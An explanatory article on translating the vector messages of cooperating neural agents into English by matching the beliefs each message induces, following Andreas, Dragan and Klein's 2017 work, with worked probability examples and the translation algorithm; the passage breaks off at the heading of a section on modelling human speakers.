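# Translating neural agents' messages into natural language by matching the beliefs they induce

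## The messages neural agents invent and why they are hard to translate

When researchers train neural networks together on a task that none can solve alone, the networks can learn to send one another messages. These messages are usually vectors (lists of numbers), which people cannot read. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes a way to turn them into short English phrases and introduces the problem with a driving game. Two cars, each driven by a neural network, have to cross an intersection, and neither can see the other. The networks exchange vectors at every step, and after enough training they usually avoid a collision.

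A safe crossing doesn't show what information the vectors carry. Each car might report its exact coordinates at every step, or signal only when it enters and leaves the intersection, and either would prevent a crash. If the cars used English, anyone could tell which they were doing by reading the transcript. Instead, the observer has something like (1.0, 2.3, −0.3, 0.4, −1.2, 1.1), an example that Andreas and colleagues showed in their talk slides beside the translation "all clear". According to the slides, translation would help people work alongside autonomous systems, diagnose their errors and learn from the solutions they find.

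The 2017 paper called this kind of code "neuralese". Langtree (2026), in *Neuralese Recurrence*, traces the word to "mentalese", the philosopher Jerry Fodor's name for a hypothetical language of thought, and credits *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast from 2025, with popularizing the phrase "neuralese recurrence". By then the sense had shifted. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses the word for reasoning that a language model does in a form people cannot reliably read, and Quanta Magazine (2025) describes one such model, Coconut, which reasons in a continuous mathematical space instead of in words. The older sense, which always involves a sender, a receiver and a shared task, survives in work such as *Neural Babel*, where neuralese is a vector that a speaker network sends to a listener network.

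### How two networks come to share a code

Communication is worth learning only if the agents share a goal and each lacks some of the facts. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) tests agents under these conditions. All the agents receive the same reward, and each has a private observation of the world. Besides its ordinary actions, an agent can send messages, whose meanings nobody decides in advance. A message has no direct effect on the world or the reward, so it can increase the reward only by changing what its receiver does.

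It is hard for agents to learn to communicate from reward alone, because the sender and receiver must happen on the same convention at the same time. A useful message is rewarded only if the receiver already responds to it correctly. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from trying that message again.

Foerster and colleagues' second method depends much less on luck. During training, they connect the output of one agent's network directly to the input of the other's. Training a neural network means computing gradients, which measure how much a slight change to a given number inside the network would change the error, and then adjusting the network to reduce that error. The receiver's error produces a gradient for every number in the message, and these gradients pass back through the channel into the sender. The sender's settings then move in the direction that would have made the message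 more useful. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) divides later methods in the same way, into "reinforced" methods that learn from feedback such as reward and "differentiable" ones that pass gradients between agents. Nothing in either kind of training pushes the messages towards words or gives a single number in the vector a meaning of its own.

The resulting codes work. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, trained up to ten cars at a time to pass through a junction on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car could see only the 3-by-3 block around it but could broadcast a continuous vector to all the others. A run failed if any two cars collided within 40 steps. The best version failed in 1.6% of runs, compared with 9.4% for the same kind of network without communication. When the researchers removed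 the cars' vision, a communicating version still succeeded 90% of the time, so the vectors must have carried a good deal of information about where the cars were.

### The game in symbols, and the agent of 2017

Andreas and colleagues describe all games of this kind with the same notation. There are two players, a and b. At each step, player a makes an observation, x_a, and receives the message b sent at the previous step, z_b. It then takes an action, u_a, and sends a new message, z_a. Player b does the same. The two actions change the world, which gives both players new observations and a shared reward.

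It often helps to consider only one direction of communication, with a as the speaker and b as the listener. Then x_a is the speaker state, x_b is the listener context, z is the message and u is the listener's action. In the driving game, the speaker state consists of the car's position, orientation, goal and map.

Two probability distributions describe how a player behaves. The first, p(z | x), is the probability that a player who observes x sends the message z. The second, p(u | x, z), is the probability that a player who observes x and receives z takes the action u. Together they form the player's policy, and Andreas and colleagues assume that both players in a game follow the same one. They treat this policy as a language because it determines how speakers choose messages and how listeners respond to them. People who play the same game also have a policy, but their messages are words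 instead of vectors, and translation maps messages in one policy to messages in the other.

The agents in the 2017 experiments are recurrent Q-networks. A Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a certain action now, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by 0.9. "Recurrent" means that the network passes a memory vector to itself from one step to the next. At each step, the network takes in the observation, its memory and the other player's message, and outputs a Q-value for every possible action, a new memory and a new message. The network has one hidden layer of 256 units, its memory holds 256 numbers and its message holds 64.

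Andreas and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 to the channel, which slightly alters each of the 64 numbers in a message. Foerster and colleagues had already found noise essential for training, but it is also useful for translation. Without noise, the network would send one exact vector for a given observation and memory, and even a slightly different vector would have probability zero in that state. With noise, p(z | x) decreases smoothly with distance from the typical message, so one can calculate how probable the same vector would have been in another state.

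### Reference games

Driving takes many steps, and a message may matter only several steps later. A reference game strips communication down to a single exchange. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, adapted theirs from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. It goes like this:

1. The experimenter draws two images at random and marks one of them as the target.
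2. The sender sees both images and knows which one is the target.
3. The sender picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary that has no meaning at the outset.
4. The receiver sees the two images and the symbol, but not the mark, and points at an image.
5. Both players get 1 if the receiver has pointed at the target and 0 otherwise.

In the notation above, x_a is the pair of images together with the mark, x_b is the pair alone, and u is the act of pointing. The listener acts correctly exactly when it correctly infers the speaker's state, so these games are a clean test of a translation. Andreas and colleagues used two such games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds. Their agents sent vectors instead of symbols.

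Lazaridou and colleagues' networks learned the game almost perfectly on photographs of 463 kinds of object. One type of sender reached 99% success with two symbols, even when 100 were available. The researchers interpreted the two symbols as a rough division into living and non-living things. But many random pairs contain two animals or two vehicles, and a receiver that learned only "living" would have to guess between two animals. The symbols therefore almost certainly conveyed something more, though the success rate doesn't show what.

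### Earlier attempts to read the messages

Before 2017, researchers usually grouped similar messages and worked out by hand what each group meant. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this for a simulated traffic junction. They plotted the message vectors and found that most lay close to zero, which suggests that the cars stayed silent unless they had something to report. The rest formed distinct clusters. They then ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded the vectors and the cars' positions whenever one car braked. Vectors from three of the clusters consistently appeared when a car was in a particular place (either of two places for one cluster), and they coincided with the other car braking where the two might collide. This method is persuasive for a small junction, where a person can guess which facts matter, but it depends on that guess, and someone has to repeat the work for every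 new game.

Lazaridou and colleagues instead tied the symbols to English during training. They trained the sender half the time on the reference game and half on naming objects in photographs with 100 ordinary labels, and the two tasks shared part of the network. When the target belonged to one of the labelled kinds, the sender chose the right label in 47% of cases, against 1% by chance. The researchers then trained a sender on a game with different images, most of which showed nothing that the labels named. People who saw the sender's word and two images, and were asked which image fitted the word best, picked the right one in 68% of cases. Some of the words suited images they didn't literally describe. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who judged that pair picked the right image.

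However, the method needs labels for the things in the game, and Andreas and colleagues point out that it applies only to reference games. It also alters the sender, so using it to translate the messages of an existing pair of agents requires retraining them.

### Why ordinary machine translation does not apply

A conventional translation system learns from parallel texts, in which the same content appears in both languages. No such texts exist for neuralese and English, because nobody speaks both. Researchers can only record agents playing with other agents and people playing with other people.

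Since people and agents play the same game, one way to translate an agent's vector is to find the states in which the agent sends it and choose what people most often say in those states. Andreas and colleagues use this procedure, direct translation, as their baseline. Its weakness is that people and agents may choose to talk about different things. In an example from Andreas and colleagues' slides, one player reports a move from square (0,3) to square (1,4), while another player in the same situation says "in the intersection". Both messages are true, but they mean different things. In another example, two speakers respond to an integral formula for the Riemann zeta function, one with "not sure" and the other with "yes". Direct translation would pair these answers because they occur in the same situation, although neither is a translation of the other.

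More recordings would not fix this. They would make the counts more accurate, but the counts would still measure what people tend to say in a state rather than what a listener learns from a message.

### Beliefs, and how far apart two beliefs are

The agents and the people have the game's states in common. A vector and an English phrase can each change what a listener should believe about the speaker state, so we can compare the two resulting beliefs even though the messages look nothing alike. The comparison requires three pieces of standard mathematics.

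Bayes' rule turns a message into a belief. Leaving the listener context aside for the moment, it reads

p(x_a | z) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a) / p(z).

Suppose the other car is in the intersection 20% of the time. It sends a certain message with probability 0.9 when it is there and 0.1 when it is elsewhere. The probability that the car is in the intersection and sends the message is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it is elsewhere and sends the message is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A listener who receives the message should therefore raise the probability that the car is in the intersection from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.7.

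The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one belief differs from another. For beliefs P and Q it is the sum, over all states, of P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)). It is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose the agent's message leads to the belief just computed, 0.7 for "in the intersection" and 0.3 for "elsewhere", and some English phrase leads to 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first belief from the second is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. In the other direction it is about 0.12, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on which belief comes first. It also has no upper limit, and the first divergence would be infinite if the phrase ruled out a state that the agent's message left open.

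Total variation distance is simpler and is the same in both directions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two beliefs, which here is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. If a payoff depends on the state and always lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under the two beliefs differ by at most this distance. For example, suppose waiting is worth 1 to a driver when the other car is in the intersection and 0 when it is not. The expected value of waiting is 0.7 under the belief induced by the agent's message and 0.9 under the belief induced by the English phrase, so the difference is 0.2, the maximum possible.

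## Three tests of whether two messages mean the same

The belief that a message induces is one of three things a translator could try to preserve. The others are the situations in which speakers use the message and the action a listener takes after receiving it. Write z for the agent's vector and z′ for an English phrase that might translate it. Andreas and colleagues weigh up three tests of whether the two mean the same:

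- **Co-occurrence:** how likely people are to say z′ in the states where the agent sends z, or p(z′ | z).
- **Belief:** whether a listener should draw the same conclusion about the speaker from both, which means comparing p(x_a | z, x_b) with p(x_a | z′, x_b).
- **Behaviour:** whether a listener acts the same way after both, which means comparing p(u_b | z, x_b) with p(u_b | z′, x_b).

In simple cases the tests agree. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, recall an example that David Lewis used in 1969, Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant an attack by land and two meant an attack by sea. Suppose a second town reversed the code. One lantern in the first town and two in the second would go with the same event, give the watchers the same belief and send them to the same place, so every test would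 pair the two signals. The tests disagree when the two sides talk about different things, or when one language draws finer distinctions than the other.

### Co-occurrence and the hard question

Co-occurrence adds up, over all the states in which the agent might have sent z, the chance that a person in that state would say z′:

p(z′ | z) = Σ p(x_a | z) · p(z′ | x_a).

Direct translation picks the phrase with the highest total. This works well on parallel texts because a human translator wrote one sentence to convey the meaning of the other.

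It fails in the zeta-function example from Andreas and colleagues' talk, where most people say "not sure" and the machine answers the question. As an invented example, suppose the right answer is "yes" to half of these questions. People say "not sure" 70% of the time, whatever the right answer is. When it is yes, they say "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 10%. When it is no, they say "yes" 10% of the time and "no" 20%. The machine always sends vector A when the answer is yes and vector B when it is no.

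In the states where the machine sends A, people say "not sure" with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.2, so direct translation renders A as "not sure". It also renders B as "not sure", so a reader can't tell which answer the machine gave.

Belief matching compares what a listener believes after each message. Vector A makes a listener certain that the answer is yes. "Not sure" leaves the probability of yes at one half, because people say it equally often whatever the answer is. "Yes" raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, and "no" lowers it to one third. The KL divergence of A's belief from each of these is about 0.69 for "not sure", 0.41 for "yes" and 1.10 for "no", so belief matching picks "yes", the closest of the three. The match is still poor, because people who say "yes" are often wrong.

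The two tests differ because a belief depends only on how a phrase's frequency varies from state to state, not on how common the phrase is overall. If people said "yes" a tenth as often on both kinds of question, the belief of a listener who heard it would still be two thirds, but its co-occurrence with A would drop from 0.2 to 0.02. Andreas and colleagues point out that belief matching can therefore find the right phrase even if people rarely use it.

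### Belief and behaviour

The 2017 paper calls the belief test "semantic". The test's formula includes the listener context x_b because the same words can convey different things to different listeners. For example, "the darker one" means navy in one pair of colours and grey in another. Two messages therefore have the same meaning only if they induce the same belief in every context where they occur. The test works best when someone wants to know what the speaker observed, as in a reference game or when an engineer reads a transcript.

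The behaviour test, which the paper calls "pragmatic", works best when only the outcome matters. "I'm in the intersection" and "my brakes have failed" convey different facts, but either should make an approaching driver stop, so they work equally well if the aim is to prevent a crash.

For a listener who acts only on its beliefs and its own observation, matching beliefs is a stricter test than matching behaviour. Two messages that induce the same belief will lead such a listener to the same action, but many different beliefs can also lead to the same action. A translator that matches behaviour can therefore choose any phrase that produces the right action, even if the phrase is false.

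### Translating "hexagon"

Andreas and colleagues show this with a game about a square, a hexagon and a circle. One language has a name for each shape. The other has only two words, "few" for the square, which has few sides, and "many" for the hexagon and the circle. The speaker learns which shape is the target and sends a word to the listener, who must then pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the target's size. The circle is small and the other two shapes are large, as Andreas (2018) explains in *Learning from Language*.

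If the three shapes are equally likely, a listener who takes each word at face value should believe and do the following:

| Word | Square | Hexagon | Circle | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | large |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | large |
| "many" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either, at even odds |

Speakers of the exact language always win, while speakers of the coarse language win at most two times out of three, because "many" leaves the listener guessing between a large shape and a small one. Without any words, a listener could also win two times out of three by always pulling "large".

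Under the belief test, a translator should render "hexagon" as "many" in the coarse language. The KL divergence from the belief induced by "hexagon" to the one induced by "many" is log 2, or about 0.69. For "few" it is infinite, because "few" rules out the true shape. Total variation distance gives the same ranking, with 0.5 for "many" and 1, the maximum, for "few".

Under the behaviour test, "hexagon" translates to "few", because the listener always pulls the "large" lever after "hexagon" and "few" is the only coarse word that guarantees the same pull. With this translation, the listener pulls the right lever but is completely wrong about the shape.

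The false translation does score higher. Both translators render "square" as "few" and "circle" as "many". With belief matching, the listener is always right about the square and right half the time about the other two, for a score of two thirds. With behaviour matching, the listener is also always right about the hexagon, which raises the score to five sixths. In effect, the behaviour translator uses "few" to mean "large". A listener who noticed this could reinterpret both words and win every time, but "few" would then no longer mean what it means in the coarse language.

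### Why the 2017 method uses belief

Andreas and colleagues grant that behaviour would be the natural choice if people and agents only needed to work together. But they also want people to form true beliefs about how a trained system works and what distinctions it draws. Someone who read "few" every time the target was a hexagon would wrongly conclude that the network could not tell hexagons from squares, and might look for a fault in its vision. "Many" is vague, but it would not lead them to that mistake.

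A correct belief is also useful for more than one decision. Suppose the listener, after pulling the lever, also had to say whether the target had four sides. If the target were a hexagon, a listener told "many" would answer correctly and one told "few" would not. A behaviour translator would have to start again with every new task, whereas the belief a message induces stays the same as long as the speaker's habits and the mix of situations do.

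Matching beliefs loses some reward, here one sixth of the maximum. Andreas and colleagues accept this loss partly because they can prove a limit on how much reward a listener loses when the beliefs match closely.

### Where the belief test comes from

In their talk, Andreas and colleagues trace the belief test to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1967 that the meaning of an utterance lies in its truth conditions. Anyone who understands "I'm going north" can sort driving situations into those where it is true and those where it is false. On their slides, they mark two situations as true and one as false. They then replace these marks with the probability of each situation when someone says the sentence (0.4, 0.2 and 0.001), and identify this distribution with the belief that the sentence induces in a listener. This change matters for neuralese because we can ask in which states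 an agent sends a vector, even though the vector has no grammar or obvious truth conditions.

However, the probabilities reflect what speakers choose to say as well as what is true. "I'm going north" is true of a car heading north through the intersection. If drivers there nearly always say "in the intersection" instead, hearing "I'm going north" is evidence that the car is somewhere else.

People seem to reason this way. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, modelled speakers as trying to be informative and listeners as using Bayesian inference to work out which object the speaker meant, and the model closely fitted people's judgements. For example, a speaker might have one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only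 one. If speakers choose each word in proportion to how well it singles out the target, they will say "blue" half the time for the blue square and a third of the time for the blue circle. If the objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should then give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

So the test the 2017 paper calls "semantic" covers much of what linguists usually call pragmatics. It also describes an ideal listener. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor neural networks generally compute such a distribution explicitly, but they rely on earlier work, including a 2009 paper by Frank, Goodman and others, which found that one can model both as if they did.

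The other source is Lewis's signalling games, from which Lazaridou and colleagues adapted their reference game. A lantern has meaning only through the rules one side follows in lighting it and the other follows in responding, and the same is true of an agent's vector. Lewis assumed that both sides choose their rules rationally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection and simple forms of learning, which brings the model much closer to a pair of neural networks in training.

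Skyrms (2010), in *The flow of information in signaling games*, also gave a general definition of what a signal conveys, with ordinary true-or-false content as a special case. For each state, Skyrms takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the state's probability after the signal to its probability before. In the shapes game, "many" raises the probabilities of the hexagon and the circle from one third to one half, so each gets a value of about 0.58. The signal rules out the square, which gets minus infinity. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, simplify this by listing the probabilities after the signal, here 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and call the list the signal's informational content. This list is the belief the signal induces in a listener with no context of its own, so a translator that matches beliefs is matching informational content.

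### The objection from function

Shea and colleagues argue that informational content isn't the only kind of content, and that it misses part of what people usually mean by "meaning". When a sender gives a different signal in every state and the receiver always responds with the worst possible act, the signals carry exactly as much information as they would if the receiver always chose the best act. Information about states therefore doesn't depend on whether the signal benefits anyone, or on why the two sides keep using it.

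They propose a second kind, functional content, which consists of the states that help to keep the signal in use. It exists only when a selection process, such as evolution or learning, maintains how the two sides behave. The baseline is the payoff each side would get if the receiver had to choose one act and perform it whatever the signal. A state counts towards a signal's functional content if the sender uses the signal in that state and both sides get more than their baseline. States that bring larger gains, or that are more likely given the signal, get more weight.

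One of their cases has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender and receiver have the same interests, and the payoffs to each are as follows:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Without signals, the receiver does best by always choosing act 3, which earns an average of 4. With signals, the pair does best when the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3, and the receiver responds to the first with act 1 and to the second with act 3. The first signal's informational content is "state 1 or state 2", with equal probability. But act 1 earns 7 in state 1 and only 4 in state 2, which is no better than the average without signals. The first signal's functional content is therefore only "state 1".

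The difference matters most when a signal can be false. Shea and colleagues describe males that advertise their quality to females with a display. High-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males that display. In their example, a male that displays is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The display rules out neither, so its informational content can't be false. Its functional content is "high quality", because both sides gain only when the male is high-quality, so a display by a low-quality male is false. Biologists who describe such males as lying need a notion of content like this one.

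The same problem arises in neuralese. Because the 2017 agents' channel is noisy, every vector has at least a tiny chance of appearing in every state, so no vector strictly rules out any state. If a message's meaning were only its informational content, these agents could never send a false message, yet one reason to translate their messages is to find their errors.

The most direct reply in defense of belief matching is that Shea and colleagues themselves treat the two kinds of content as separate and both useful, and say that the worst-act case is no problem for the informational kind. In their example, the functional content of a vervet monkey's snake call is "Snake!" even if most of the calls are false alarms. That explains why the other monkeys run for the trees, but a newcomer who wants to know whether there is a snake needs the probability of a snake given the call. Someone who reads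 a car's messages to find out where the car is also needs probabilities. Belief matching provides what a listener who knows the code could learn from a message, whether or not the receiving agent pays attention to it.

Isaac (2018) argues that an account of content drawn from standard information theory is adequate for natural meaning and changes how we should see the old worry about misrepresentation. Birch (2014), in *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems*, proposes as a compromise that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where each state has its own signal. This allows signals to be false, but the idea is difficult to apply to real signals.

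Translating messages into English also makes it possible again for some of them to be false. If belief matching translates a vector as "in the intersection" and the car sends it from a side street, the English phrase is false, and anyone who can see the car will notice. This works only if the agent makes mistakes about as rarely as people do. If the agent usually sent the vector from side streets, the vector would get a different translation, perhaps "near the intersection", which would be too vague to reveal the agent's errors.

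Functional content would also be awkward to use for translation. In the shapes game, the coarse language has no functional content if the listener responds to "many" by guessing at even odds. The speaker could do better by calling the hexagon "few", so the game gives the speaker no incentive to keep using the words as before. "Few" and "many" would get their functions from other occasions on which people talk about shapes. English phrases in the driving game also get their functions from elsewhere, since people did not learn "going north" by playing it. A translator that matched functions would need to know what had kept each phrase in use, and transcripts of the game don't contain that.

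The 2017 agents share a reward and so have no reason to deceive each other, which rules out cases like that of the displaying males. But the two kinds of content can still differ when interests coincide completely, as in the case with three states and two signals. There, belief matching would translate the shared signal as "state 1 or state 2". This is what the listener learns, but it omits that only state 1 makes the signal worth sending.

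## Computing the induced belief and choosing a phrase

Belief matching works out what a listener should believe after receiving the agent's vector, does the same for each phrase on a fixed list, and returns the phrase whose belief comes closest. In their talk, Andreas and colleagues call the belief an "interlingua", a term from machine translation for a neutral representation that sits between two languages. The translator needs three inputs:

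- the agent's policy, which gives the probability p(z | x) that the agent sends the vector z in state x
- transcripts of people playing the same game with each other, which show what people say in which states
- a way to sample game states, including speaker states that fit what a particular listener sees

The third input comes from the game, since its designer knows how it assigns colours or places cars. Nobody has to label vectors, and the method doesn't use rewards or the listener's actions.

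### From a message to a belief

The belief that a message z induces in a listener with context x_b is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) · p(x′_a, x_b),

where the sum runs over every possible speaker state x′_a. This is Bayes' rule with the listener context added. The context enters only through p(x_a, x_b), the probability that the two players find themselves in these two situations together. It has no effect on p(z | x_a), because the speaker picks a message without seeing what the listener sees.

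The formula as first printed in 2017 had p(x_b | x_a) in place of p(x_a, x_b), which leaves out how common each speaker state is. A 2018 version corrects this. The two formulas agree if all speaker states are equally likely beforehand, but otherwise they can differ substantially. For the car in the first section's example of Bayes' rule, the corrected formula again gives a probability of about 0.7, while the misprinted one gives 0.9.

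An invented example with three states is small enough to work through by hand. The other car is approaching the intersection, inside it or clear of it, and all three are equally likely. The listener sees nothing that would help. The first three rows of the table give the probability of each message in each state, and the last three give the resulting beliefs. (People say something else the rest of the time.)

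| | Approaching | Inside | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends z | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| People say "going" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| People say "inside" | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Belief after z | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Belief after "going" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Belief after "inside" | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Because the states are equally likely, each belief is the matching row of message probabilities divided by its total. For "inside" the total is 0.24, so a listener who hears it believes the speaker is inside with probability 0.2 / 0.24, or about 0.83. People don't say "inside" often even when they are inside, but they hardly ever say it otherwise, so a listener learns a lot from it. People say "going" often in every state, so a listener learns almost nothing from it.

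Direct translation would still choose "going". In the states where the agent sends z, people say "going" with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.16 for "inside".

### From two beliefs to a score

In a single context, the method compares the two beliefs by their KL divergence:

D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)) = Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) · log [p(x_a | z, x_b) / p(x_a | z′, x_b)].

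For "inside" this comes to 0.1 × log(0.10/0.083) + 0.8 × log(0.80/0.833) + 0.1 × log(0.10/0.083), or about 0.004. For "going" it is about 0.52. Belief matching therefore chooses "inside", although people say "going" more than four times as often in the states where the agent sends z.

One context isn't enough, however, because the same phrase can convey different things to different listeners. The score q therefore averages the divergence over situations:

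q(z, z′) = Σ p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) · D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)),

with the sum running over all pairs of speaker state and listener context. The weight of each pair is

p(x_a, x_b | z, z′) ∝ p(x_a, x_b) · p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a).

A situation gets more weight if it arises often, if the agent is likely to send z in it, and if people are likely to say z′ in it. A situation in which people would never say z′ gets zero weight, which is a problem for the method's guarantee.

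Suppose the listener in the driving example can see the intersection half the time. If it sees a car there, it already knows that the state is "inside", and no message changes its belief. If it sees an empty intersection, the car is either approaching or clear. The vector and the two phrases are each equally likely in both of those states, so all three leave the listener at even odds. The divergence is therefore zero whenever the listener can see, which halves the average scores to 0.002 for "inside" and 0.26 for "going" and leaves their ranking unchanged.

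### Why the weights must add up to one

The weights above are correct only up to a constant that differs for each phrase. Leaving out this constant would favor phrases that people rarely say when the agent sends z, because a phrase with tiny weights gets a tiny total even if it matches poorly.

Suppose people in the driving example also say "sorry" one time in a thousand, whatever the state. "Sorry" conveys nothing about where the car is, and its divergence from z is 0.46, over a hundred times that of "inside". But if each weight is just the product of the three probabilities, the weights add up to 0.055 for "inside" and only 0.00033 for "sorry". The scores are then 0.00021 for "inside" and 0.00015 for "sorry", so "sorry" is chosen because its score is lower.

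Dividing each phrase's weights by their total solves the problem. "Sorry" goes back to 0.46 and "inside" to 0.004. The division fails for a phrase that never occurs in the same state as z, because its weights add up to zero. This doesn't happen if the model of human speech gives every phrase at least a small probability in every state, as a network that outputs a probability for each phrase normally does.

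### Algorithm 1

The exact score requires two sums over all possible situations, one inside the other, which is out of the question for most games. The algorithm replaces both with random samples:

```
Algorithm 1: Translating messages

given: a phrase inventory L

function TRANSLATE(z)
    return the z′ in L with the lowest q̂(z, z′)

function q̂(z, z′)
    # sample contexts and distractors
    for i = 1 … n:
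        draw (x_a[i], x_b[i]) from p(x_a, x_b)
        draw x′_a[i] from p(x_a | x_b[i])

    # compute context weights
    w̃[i] ← p(z | x_a[i]) · p(z′ | x_a[i])
    w[i] ← w̃[i] / Σ_j w̃[j]

    # compute divergences
    k[i] ← Σ over x in {x_a[i], x′_a[i]} of
               p(x | z, x_b[i]) · log( p(x | z, x_b[i]) / p(x | z′, x_b[i]) )

    return Σ_i w[i] · k[i]
```

q̂ is an estimate of q. Each round draws a real situation and then a "distractor", another state the speaker might have been in, given what the listener sees. The algorithm computes how well each message would let the listener tell the speaker's real state from the distractor, and compares the results.

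Sampling draws common states more often, so the samples already reflect how common each state is. To get the belief over the sampled states, the program only has to divide each state's p(z | x) by the sum of these values across the samples. Multiplying by the state's prior probability as well would count the prior twice. The procedure therefore needs only the probability that the agent or a person would use a given message in a given state.

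A run on the driving example with three samples might go like this:

| True state | Distractor | Weight for "inside" | Divergence for "inside" | Weight for "going" | Divergence for "going" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Clear | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Inside | Approaching | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Clear | Inside | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

In the second row, for instance, a listener choosing between "inside" and "approaching" should give "inside" a probability of 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 after the vector, 0.91 after the phrase "inside" and 0.47 after "going". The first row contributes nothing, because none of the three messages helps tell "approaching" from "clear". The final scores are about 0.002 for "inside" and 0.35 for "going". Both are lower than the exact values of 0.004 and 0.52, but "inside" still scores far lower than "going", so the right phrase is still chosen.

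In their talk, Andreas and colleagues describe a brute-force search that scores every phrase and keeps the one with the lowest score. Their slides show four candidates, "going north" (0.5), "crossing the intersection" (2.3), "I'm done" (0.2) and "after you" (9.7), of which the translator would choose "I'm done". The search returns a phrase even if every candidate is a bad match, so the winning score is worth checking too.

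Translation from English into neuralese works the same way with the roles swapped. The phrase is the first argument of q, and the translator searches over vectors. Because there are infinitely many vectors, in practice it needs a finite list of candidates, such as vectors recorded while the agents played.

### What sampling can miss

In a reference game, sampling takes very little computation because the listener can see both images, so the speaker can be in only two states, one for each possible target. The distractor is either the other target, which completes the belief, or the same target again, which adds nothing.

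Driving is much harder because an 8-by-8 grid allows up to 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384 combinations of position, orientation and goal, though the roads rule out many of them. A handful of distractors is a small sample of the places where the other car might be.

Suppose the agent sends a vector in only one of 1,000 states. One phrase fits ten states, including the right one, and a vaguer phrase fits a hundred, including those ten. People are equally likely to say a phrase in any state it fits and never say it elsewhere. The exact divergences are log 10, or 2.3, for the first phrase and log 100, or 4.6, for the second, so the translator should pick the more precise phrase. But only about one sampled situation in 1,000 will be the state in which the agent sends the vector. The others get no weight, so the score may depend on a single distractor. With probability 0.9, that distractor lies outside all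 hundred states (or is the true state itself), and both phrases score zero, which leaves the translator no basis for choosing between them.

More samples would solve this, as would more distractors for each sample. The researchers describe drawing a sequence of distractors, although the pseudocode shows only one. Using the same samples for every phrase would also help. As written, the algorithm draws new samples each time it calls q̂, so some of the difference between two phrases' scores is due to chance.

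The sampler also has to match how the game is played. Trained cars and human drivers may well spend their time in different places, for instance if one group waits at the junction and the other slows down long before it. The method uses a single distribution over states for both, so an error in that distribution distorts the beliefs on both sides, possibly by different amounts.

### A stand-in for the agent

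In principle the agent's own network supplies p(z | x). The channel noise spreads its messages around a centre m(x), the vector it would send in state x without noise, so that

p(z | x) ∝ exp(−‖z − m(x)‖² / (2 × 0.3²)),

where ‖z − m(x)‖ is the ordinary distance between the two vectors. (For vectors this is a probability density, but the units cancel in Bayes' rule.) At a distance of 1, the density is about 260 times lower than at the centre. At a distance of 2, it is about 4.5 billion times lower.

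These distances aren't large for a message of 64 numbers. Two vectors that differ by 0.25 in every position are 2 apart. So even with the noise, a listener who knew the code would often be almost certain of the state. More noise would give smoother beliefs but would also blur distinctions that the agent makes. A translator that added noise only for its own calculations would have to guess the right amount. Here the noise was in the channel during training, so the agents had to learn messages that worked despite it, and the formula uses the same spread that the receiver faced.

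The difficulty is that the agent's message depends on both x and the memory vector h carried over from earlier steps, so its policy defines p(z | x, h). The researchers could have averaged over h with another round of sampling, but they found it simpler to train a second network on the agent's behavior to predict its message from x alone. This network has one hidden layer of 128 units, half as many as the agent's.

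The translator therefore relies on an approximation of the agent. This hardly matters in a reference game, where there is only one exchange and nothing to remember, but it might in the driving game. Suppose a car in a certain position sends a vector with one of its 64 entries near +1 if it has been waiting and near −1 if it has just arrived. If the second network predicts a single typical vector for each state, its best guess for that entry is 0, which the car never sends. Both real messages are then about 260 times less probable in that state than the predicted one, and the translator may conclude that the car was somewhere else. The translator also loses anything a message conveys about the past, because the belief covers only what the speaker observes now.

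### A stand-in for people

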